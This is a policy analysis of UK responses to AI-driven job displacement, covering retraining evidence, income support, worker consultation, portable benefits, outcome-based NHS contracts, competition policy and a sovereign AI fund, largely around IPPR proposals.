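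The clerk takes home about £2,090 a month. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, pays a single person about £425 a month before any help with rent. It excludes most full-time students and anyone with more than £16,000 in savings. Even if the clerk qualified, they would lose about £20,000 in income over a year of training. Student loans cover some living costs on certain higher-level courses, but the clerk would have to repay them.

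### What evaluations of retraining have found

Much of the best evidence comes from the United States. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan compared the earnings of displaced workers in Washington State who did and did not enrol at a community college. A year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, maths and science courses raised them by 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women, while less technical courses added little or nothing. With a 9 per cent rise, the clerk would take home about £1,900 more a year and need roughly a decade to recover the £20,000, which might be acceptable at 45 but probably not at 58.

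Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that combined retraining with longer unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. Using data on about 300,000 people, Hyman compared similar workers whose applications went, largely by chance, to stricter or more lenient officials. Approval raised workers' total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

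An earlier evaluation of the same programme by Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) found that participants still earned less than a matched comparison group four years after losing their jobs. Hyman's design is more convincing, because people who lose jobs to trade may have worse prospects than other unemployed workers who look similar in the data. The fading gains are still a concern for Jung's proposals, since AI could also make the new skills less valuable.

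Personal advice may offer better value than a training course. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Kenneth Fortson and colleagues randomly assigned American jobseekers to different levels of help. Those offered one-to-one support earned more over the next 30 months than those offered only basic services such as job listings. Access to training funds did not raise earnings further over that period, although many people without those funds found training elsewhere. This supports the guidance part of a National Employment Service.

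A French experiment supports Jung's concern about crowding more directly. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and colleagues report varying the share of young, educated jobseekers who received help finding work across 235 local labour markets. After eight months, those who received help were more likely to have a stable job than those who did not. The gains later faded, and came partly at the expense of jobseekers outside the programme, especially where work was scarce.

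### Income support and lower-paid work

Longer benefits give people time to look for a suitable job, but a long absence from work can make employers less willing to hire them. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber studied Austria, where workers aged 40 and over could claim benefits for 39 weeks and those just below that age for 30 weeks. In *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (2017), they found that the longer entitlement raised wages in the next job by about 0.5 per cent. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender used a similar age limit in Germany and found that longer benefits slightly lowered wages, mainly because people stayed out of work longer. Since the effect on later pay is small either way, the main case for more generous benefits is that they prevent hardship.

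Wage insurance avoids some of this difficulty because it pays people after they return to work. Under the American version, displaced workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. For the clerk who moves into care at £25,760, half the difference would be about £2,100 a year.

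None of these studies tests a payment for people who resign to retrain, which is the gap Jung identified. Some of the money would go to people who were going to change career anyway. Limiting the payment to jobs threatened by AI would require officials to decide which jobs those are, and economists cannot yet agree on that. People who lose a job also have the same bills to cover whatever the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead argues for a stronger safety net in the US for people who lose a job for any reason.

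### Consultation rights and portable benefits

Some of Jung's IPPR colleagues want workers to have more influence before redundancies begin. In May 2026 IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposed that employers disclose their use of AI to staff and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. It also called for new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards. Workers told IPPR about AI systems that set their schedules, monitored their productivity or replaced junior and freelance roles.

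UK law already requires collective consultation when an employer proposes at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days. By then the employer may have bought the software and redesigned the work, so a duty to consult earlier could make a real difference. The Labour MP Allison Gardner told Vickers that the law restricts dismissing workers and rehiring them on worse terms, but has no equivalent rule about replacing them with an algorithm. Gardner suggested making employers justify such decisions and help affected workers gain new skills.

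Consultation mainly involves people who already have jobs. Klein Teeselink's results suggest that highly exposed firms have adjusted largely by reducing junior posts and hiring. A firm that stops recruiting makes nobody redundant, and the graduates it would have hired are not there to be consulted.

IPPR's report proposes portable benefits for people who move between employers. A worker support levy would build up a shared fund, and each worker would have a digital wallet to spend on training, legal help, union membership or other services from accredited organisations. The stated aim is a modern form of "flexicurity", which combines easy movement between jobs with strong income support and training. The scheme would suit a freelance copywriter with no employer to pay for a course. A school leaver who had never worked would presumably have little in the wallet, so the scheme would still need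 public money for new entrants.

How the levy is calculated matters too. Sasjkia Otto points out in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody* that employers pay the existing apprenticeship levy according to their payroll. A company with a £20m payroll owes £85,000 a year at the current rate of 0.5 per cent, after an allowance. If it uses AI to cut that payroll to £16m, it owes £65,000, just as more people need retraining. A levy on profits would not reward the cut, but it would raise less from multinationals that declare their profits elsewhere.

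Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job* gives a survey finding from the report that is hard to interpret. One in 25 would be well over a million people, but payrolled employment fell by only 101,000 in the year to July. Many could have found other work, or lost freelance clients rather than payrolled jobs, but people often cannot know why an employer let them go.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

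In April 2026 Powell and Jung listed Jung's paper *A pandemic preparedness approach to AI labour market disruption* as forthcoming. It had apparently not appeared by early December, when it was not among the latest publications on Jung's IPPR page.

The comparison in its title is partly useful. In 2020 the government set up the furlough scheme within weeks, paying 80 per cent of wages up to £2,500 a month for people whose work had stopped. That suited a temporary shock, because most employers still wanted their staff afterwards. If software has taken over a clerk's work, furlough would only postpone the redundancy, so support after a lasting shock has to help people move into other jobs.

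Roa Powell, writing alone in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, describes a "timing trap". A government will not realistically make major spending changes before the damage is visible, but by then it may be too late to build what it needs. Powell wants detailed scenario planning to start now, including plans to tax the gains from AI.

A partial solution is to pass the law early but spend the money only when unemployment rises. In the US, the Extended Benefits programme automatically lengthens unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A British scheme could work similarly, replacing 60 per cent of a £30,000 salary for a year. It would cost £1.8bn at the Tony Blair Institute's expected peak of 100,000 job losses a year, but £79bn if all 4.4 million losses in IPPR's central scenario arrived together. The lower cost could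 be met through an ordinary spending decision. The higher one would need a new source of revenue, so the same scheme could not simply expand to cover it.

The government has begun to plan for severe disruption. Koopman (2026), in *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*, reports that in September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a contingency plan one of his top priorities. The plan could include changes to labour policy and regulation. Narayan said there was no evidence yet that AI had reduced overall UK employment, but that official figures might miss firms that were quietly hiring fewer people.

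### What the UK offers now

The work and pensions minister Andrew Western set out the government's existing support in three written answers between September and November, published by the UK Parliament as *Unemployment*, *Employment* and *Labour Market* (all 2026). This support does more for people who want to use AI than for people who need a different career.

| What a worker needs | Main support | What is missing |
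|---|---|---|
| Advice | Work coaches for people looking for work | Career guidance before redundancy |
| Training | Free AI courses; short courses with work placements | Long courses with living costs paid |
| Income | Universal Credit | Payments linked to previous earnings |
| A new job | Jobs Guarantee placements for young people | An equivalent for older workers |

AI Skills Boost offers free AI training to every adult and aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. The government is investing £187m in digital and AI learning. Spread over 10 million people, that is less than £19 each, although technology companies also provide training. The training could help the payroll clerk do their current job better, which is augmentation, but it will not qualify the clerk for social work. Local projects are smaller. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to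 gain practical AI* (2026) describes four in Barnsley that share just over £800,000.

A 2025 government green paper, *Pathways to Work*, proposed a time-limited unemployment insurance payment of about £138 a week. That would be roughly £600 a month, still less than a third of the clerk's take-home pay.

The youth guarantee offers paid work to eligible young people who have spent 18 months on Universal Credit without earning or learning. Jung welcomed it in the interview with Vickers, but asked who would offer and pay for the jobs, and whether they would be in industries with a future. The government has since agreed to pay for the placements and is developing some that involve AI, but the question about industries is still open. Lord Knight, a former employment minister, was also worried about middle-aged workers who lose hope of starting again. The guarantee does not cover them.

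Skills England, the agency that identifies skills needs, has ten priority sectors, but Vickers reports that only 57 per cent of recent apprenticeship starts were in priority occupations. Jung wants the government to signal more boldly where demand will last. This is difficult because Skills England expects some of the largest increases in demand in digital technologies, while Klein Teeselink's study found that vacancies fell most sharply for technical roles such as software engineers and data analysts. Adult social care is less exposed to AI, but its growth depends on public funding that ministers have not yet committed.

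Better evidence may come from the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on employment and living standards. It received another £23m in the October Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists spending of £10m a year on understanding how AI will reshape jobs and an additional £120m for the AI Security Institute. The research could show where workers are in trouble, but another part of government would have to help them.

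Responsibility for that help is still scattered. In *Prepare or decline*, the Labour MP Liz Kendall (2026) complains that AI has not been a top government priority and no longer has a dedicated department. Kendall wants a named AI minister in every department, with plans linked to the next Spending Review. An AI Taskforce has led the overall strategy since July, but it is not the central institution for jobs that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan proposed. A payroll clerk moving into social care would need a training place, an income during the course and a council with money to hire, and no single body is responsible for providing all three.

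## Directing AI innovation through public spending, regulation and ownership

Jung and several colleagues want the government to influence which AI products companies choose to build, in addition to responding to those choices with tax changes, ringfencing and retraining. The idea builds on the job-centric industrial strategy that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan proposed in 2024, which dealt mainly with employment.

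When the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, Jung welcomed it in IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025). He wanted the government to use AI for its missions, long-term goals such as better public health, rather than take a "scattergun approach". A month later, in IPPR's *Revealed* (2025), he asked politicians to decide what AI should achieve as well as whether it was safe. In April, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan called this "directionism" in *The direction of AI innovation in the UK* (2025), to distinguish it from policies that spread AI faster or limit its risks.

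Powell and Jung centred their April 2026 paper on AI directionism. They argue that businesses will mostly drive AI progress without help, but will not shape it in the public interest. An app that keeps 100 people out of hospital benefits them and frees NHS beds, but its developer earns only what someone agrees to pay for it. Investors may therefore prefer software that writes marketing emails, even if the health app is worth more to society.

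### What UK AI companies work on

To see where companies were putting their effort, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan started with a directory of AI organisations from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. They added 63 that it had missed and removed those no longer operating, which left about 3,200. They used an AI search tool to collect information on each one, then used GPT-4 to classify its product by whether it solved a narrow problem or improved processes in general, and whether it was for one sector or many. For example, software that detects damp in homes solves a narrow problem in one sector, while analytics for any business improves processes in general across many.

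Only 15 per cent offered a specific solution in a specific sector. The other 85 per cent included consultancies and companies selling general tools to a single sector. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan think specific applications are more likely to bring rapid change, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They accept that general tools can matter just as much over time, as electric motors did once factories reorganised around them.

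The two researchers checked the sources and summaries for 50 organisations and found them accurate, but they call the results "indicative and experimental". Even an accurately summarised organisation may be placed in a debatable category. The database also leaves out organisations that use AI without selling it, such as a hospital that builds its own tool to prevent falls.

Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of social value, because it gives every company equal weight. A general transcription tool that saves 10,000 social workers an hour each week may do more good than a specialised health app with no users.

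The sector results depend on similar judgements. Of 200 specialised health applications, 24 were for prevention and none connected health services with schools, employers and other local organisations. In transport, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan judged that 19 of 211 companies, or 9 per cent, did work clearly aligned with the government's goals, such as planning journeys across buses and trains. They did not count 32 companies developing autonomous vehicles as aligned. Including them, on the grounds that driverless minibuses could serve villages that have no bus, would raise the share to 24 per cent.

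The absence of community health products is more striking, but it doesn't necessarily mean that developers have overlooked a good opportunity. Powell and Jung say that a lack of community health infrastructure is a major obstacle. For example, an app can't refer someone to a local exercise class if there are none.

### Engineers, market rules and liability

Powell and Jung propose placing AI engineers in schools, hospitals and councils. An engineer who spent a term in a school might find that teachers lose time copying attendance records between systems, and fix that, whereas a head teacher choosing from suppliers' demonstrations might buy software that predicts exam results. The engineers would test small applications and report to a central team, which would expand the best ones. The Ministry of Justice has tried this approach, and the government already employs engineers in its Incubator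 for AI.

England has about 22,000 state schools. Hiring one engineer for every 20 schools, at £90,000 a year per engineer, would cost about £100m a year. That is affordable if schools can reuse each other's solutions, but poor value if each school's records need a different solution.

Regulation can create demand. The UK's zero-emission vehicle mandate began in 2024 by requiring 22 per cent of each manufacturer's new car sales to be zero-emission, and the share rises over time. A manufacturer that falls short can buy allowances from a competitor or pay a penalty, so an electric model that loses a little money may still be worth selling.

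Powell and Jung suggest a similar rule requiring a rising share of data centres to use AI to move electricity use away from peak hours. The car mandate sets a result and leaves the engineering to manufacturers, but this rule would prescribe the technology. A data centre that could cut its peak demand more cheaply with batteries would still have to buy AI. Requiring a given cut in peak demand would avoid this waste, though it might bring AI companies less business.

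Jung's proposals would also require independent experts to audit high-risk AI products, which would create a market for auditors and testing tools. The government would need to decide who appoints the auditors, because auditors chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient.

Clear liability rules would affect buyers more than developers. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save a hospital £100,000 a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of a £5m claim. If the hospital is liable, it can subtract the expected £50,000 a year in claims from the saving and may still buy the tool. If the supplier is liable, the hospital can compare the saving with a somewhat higher price. If nobody knows who is liable, a cautious manager won't buy it. Powell and Jung want standards to settle such questions, including for AI agents, which have no standard record of their actions to check after a mistake.

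### Buying fewer hospital admissions

Public bodies usually buy software licences or equipment. Powell and Jung want more contracts that pay for results, such as fewer hospital admissions. The University of Cambridge (2025) also recommends using the NHS as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer that helps UK AI companies grow.

An NHS body might, for example, be responsible for 10,000 frail patients who normally have 3,000 emergency admissions a year. Under a licence, it would pay £400,000 for software that predicts which patients are at risk, whether or not anyone acts on the predictions. Under an outcome contract, it would pay £1,500 for each admission avoided, so the supplier would earn £450,000 if admissions fell by 300. Because the supplier would earn nothing from predictions alone, it would have a reason to pay nurses to phone the patients.

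If an admission costs £3,000 on average, the 300 avoided admissions are worth £900,000. Most of that would not be a cash saving for the NHS, because the wards would still need staff and other patients would fill the beds. The NHS would treat more people, but it would have to pay the supplier's £450,000 from other funds.

The supplier could also be paid for improvements that would have happened anyway. Suppose it picks 1,000 patients who had two admissions each last year. Many of them had an unusually bad year, so their admissions might fall from 2,000 to 1,200 without any help. A contract that compared the two years would pay the supplier £1.2m for a fall it did not cause. Martin Roland and Gary Abel warned in *Reducing emergency admissions* (2012) that this effect, known as regression to the mean, makes many such schemes look successful when they are not.

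A hospital could improve the figures by keeping patients under observation without formally admitting them. More seriously, someone who needed a bed might not get one. Since 2012, the US has penalised hospitals when too many patients are readmitted within 30 days. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues, in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (2018), found that deaths after discharge then rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, although other researchers dispute that the penalties caused the rise. An outcome contract would also need to track deaths and emergency visits, and leave the decision to admit with doctors who gain nothing from it.

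Offering the service to a randomly chosen half of the patients would deal with regression to the mean. If that half had 1,350 admissions and the other half 1,500, the service would probably have caused the gap of 150, since chance would typically produce a gap of about 55. With only 1,000 patients in total, the same 10 per cent reduction would be a gap of 15, and chance would typically produce 17, so the payment would depend largely on luck. This supports Powell and Jung's case for a central procurement team that combines demand from many public bodies.

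Small companies might not survive the year or more before payment, so Jung and Srinivasa Desikan propose a central fund to share the cost of early trials. They cite Covid-19 vaccines, for which governments paid for some of the development and promised to buy the ones that worked. But few public services have results as easy to test as a vaccine's effectiveness, which trials could measure fairly clearly.

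### Competition and other kinds of AI

A hospital that stores its records with one cloud provider may buy that provider's AI even if a smaller company's product is better, because moving the records would cost too much. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held almost two-thirds of the global cloud market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. Powell and Jung cite the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which found that concentration in this market raises costs and reduces choice.

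A 2024 law already lets the CMA set rules for companies with entrenched power before they cause harm. The CMA could, for instance, require Google to negotiate fair terms with the publishers whose work its AI answers use. Powell and Jung think the obstacle to using these powers is political. They note that the government has told the CMA to give more weight to investment and replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive. In August 2026 Powell, writing alone in IPPR's *Bottleneck Britain*, asked ministers to tell the CMA that bold enforcement is good for growth.

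Ministers also have to consider the American response. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks on a UK-US technology agreement have restarted but remain stuck on the UK's digital services tax and online safety rules. American companies announced £31bn of investment alongside the original deal. Powell and Jung propose that European governments enforce their rules together, since technology companies could hardly abandon the whole European market.

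Powell and Jung also want public money to support alternatives to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A council can run an open-source model on its own computers, so no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price. They cite an estimate by the research company Public First that open-source AI could be worth £40bn to the UK over a decade.

The case for specialised models is more mixed. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe how Bloomberg trained a model on its own financial data, and how the much larger GPT-4 then outperformed it on most financial tasks. The specialised model AlphaFold, however, succeeded at a problem general chatbots could not solve. Public support for specialised AI probably makes most sense in science, where the problem is unlike anything a general model has learned to do.

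### A public stake in AI companies

Powell and Jung want the public to own part of the AI industry through a sovereign AI fund. The government would buy shares in AI companies and use the returns to pay dividends to citizens or support displaced workers. They present this as insurance, because nobody knows whether the profits will go to the companies that develop AI or to those that use it.

The UK already has a Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in AI companies to build up the domestic industry. The government originally set aside up to £500m for it. Powell and Jung would add a commitment to share the returns and direct some of the investment toward companies whose products benefit the public.

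At its current size, the fund could not pay for much. If the whole £500m grew tenfold, an exceptional result, the £4.5bn gain would cover a single payment of about £65 to each UK resident, or about £1,000 to each of the 4.4 million people who lose their jobs in IPPR's central scenario. A dividend of £100 a year for everyone would cost about £6.9bn a year and need a fund of roughly £170bn, assuming a 4 per cent return.

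A fund of British start-ups is also poor insurance against the outcome that worries Jones, in which Britain buys American technology and the profits go abroad, because the start-ups would probably do badly then too. Shares in the large American companies would protect the public better, but buying them would do nothing for the domestic industry. The government would have to decide how much of the fund is for sharing profits and how much is for industrial policy.

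In July, Darling (2026) reported in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned. This weakens the claim that the fund gives Britain control, though it need not reduce the public's return where the government holds shares.

### When a public benefit costs jobs

AI can serve the public and still replace workers. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite Octopus Energy, a British supplier whose AI system handled 44 per cent of customer enquiries, the equivalent of 250 people's work, and scored better than staff on customer satisfaction. Unless the company gave those 250 people other work, the system displaced them.

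Outcome contracts could sharpen the conflict. Suppose the supplier in the hospital example spends £250,000 on nurses and prevents 300 admissions, making a profit of £200,000. If a £50,000 chatbot prevented 200 admissions, the supplier would receive £300,000 and make a profit of £250,000. It would choose the chatbot, although the chatbot prevents fewer admissions and employs no nurses. Paying more per prevented admission would make the nurses more attractive but leave the NHS with less of the benefit.

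Powell and Jung list augmenting staff as a separate priority, which they would pursue mainly through tax and subsidies. They do not say which aim should come first when the two conflict, and the answer could reasonably differ between services. If a hospital cannot fill its nursing posts, a chatbot that handles routine calls frees nurses for patients who need a visit. The same technology does more damage in a town where the call centre is the main employer.

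Better evidence would show how often ministers face this choice. The 2025 database had a score for whether each company's product augmented or automated work, but Jung and Srinivasa Desikan did not report the results.

### Steering AI that the UK imports

Most frontier models come from the United States, so the UK government has little say in how developers design them but more influence over how they are used. Fewer than half of the companies in the 2025 database said they were building their own models, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect much of the value in the UK to come from adapting other companies' models to particular tasks. A hospital contract can shape that work even if the underlying model is American.

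That influence matters little if the model becomes unavailable. In IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November 2026, Powell, Nayana Prakash and Jung note that the US has restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked companies to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. They conclude that the UK is unlikely to control an essential part of the AI supply chain on its own. They recommend that it manage its dependence by pooling capabilities with other middle powers until the group has something that others cannot do without.

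Researchers at the University of Oxford make a more detailed proposal along these lines. The UK would put the computers that run critical national services under British control, because a foreign provider could make servers in the UK unusable. It would also develop advanced AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, on the model of Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

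Cooperation of this kind does more to secure access to AI than to steer its development. It could stop a foreign government from switching off a hospital's AI, but it would not give the UK a say in whether an American company designs its next model to assist office workers or replace them. Countries that built a shared model could make that choice themselves, but they would first have to agree on what they wanted, and then make the model good enough for employers to choose it over the American one.

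### Can the government carry out missions?

Directionism relies on officials to choose worthwhile problems and stick with them. The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the moon could not fix its inner cities. Part of his answer was that engineers knew what a successful landing was, while people disagreed about the causes of poverty and its remedies. In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula collect more recent criticism of missions, including the warning that well-connected companies may capture the money.

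Jung and Srinivasa Desikan partly answer the first objection by breaking large goals into smaller ones. For example, "improve public health" could become a programme to improve the food available to children, with targets that a company can work toward. They cite Australia's national science agency, which divided a goal of cutting the impact of drought by 30 per cent into separate problems for farms and regions. They would start in areas such as health, where the goals are clearest, and leave some research funding outside the missions. These measures do little to prevent capture, and letting suppliers help define the problems could make it worse.

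In response to doubts about state capacity, Powell and Jung argue that missions need small teams, experiments and feedback rather than a single grand plan. They believe the UK can manage this if it keeps a narrow focus, and they see the AI Exemplars programme as a foundation. The programme tests AI in areas such as health, education and justice, but many of its projects aim to make operations smoother rather than solve the underlying problems. They want the government to expand the programme and gradually make it more ambitious.

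The Action Plan already contained parts of what Jung and Srinivasa Desikan proposed three months later.

| Proposal | Closest element of the Action Plan | What they would add |
|---|---|---|
| A unit to track how organisations use AI | Monitoring of technology and markets | Data on which problems AI is solving |
| Missions broken into specific problems | An AI lead for each mission | Targets that companies can work toward |
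| Innovation grants tied to missions | Strategic use of public computing power | Mission goals in funding decisions |
| Contracts that pay for outcomes | Faster, more flexible procurement | A central fund to share the risk |

More recent announcements lean toward faster adoption. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) describes a fund launched in June to help businesses adopt AI. In October HM Treasury presented a package to spread AI's opportunities to "every postcode", expand British AI companies and protect the country from threats. In Powell and Jung's terms, these headline aims are about acceleration and safety. Woollacott's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (2026) reports that days later the trade body UKAI called the government's approach to AI sovereignty too fragmented.

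The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce could provide the missing coordination. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced it in July, with Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as its leader. Its purpose is already disputed. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, the think tank British Progress wants it to concentrate on gaining leverage, so that the US government cannot cut off Britain's access to frontier AI at a few hours' notice. If the taskforce took this advice, it would have less time for preventive health.

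Frequent reorganisation makes all of this harder. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite work by Diane Coyle and Adam Muhtar, who found that British policymakers repeatedly failed to learn from earlier industrial policy programmes and recommended letting programmes run their course. The tracking unit was meant to be based partly in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that the government disbanded the department in July. A fair trial of outcome contracts in the NHS would need several years of results, so it would have to continue through reorganisations like this one.
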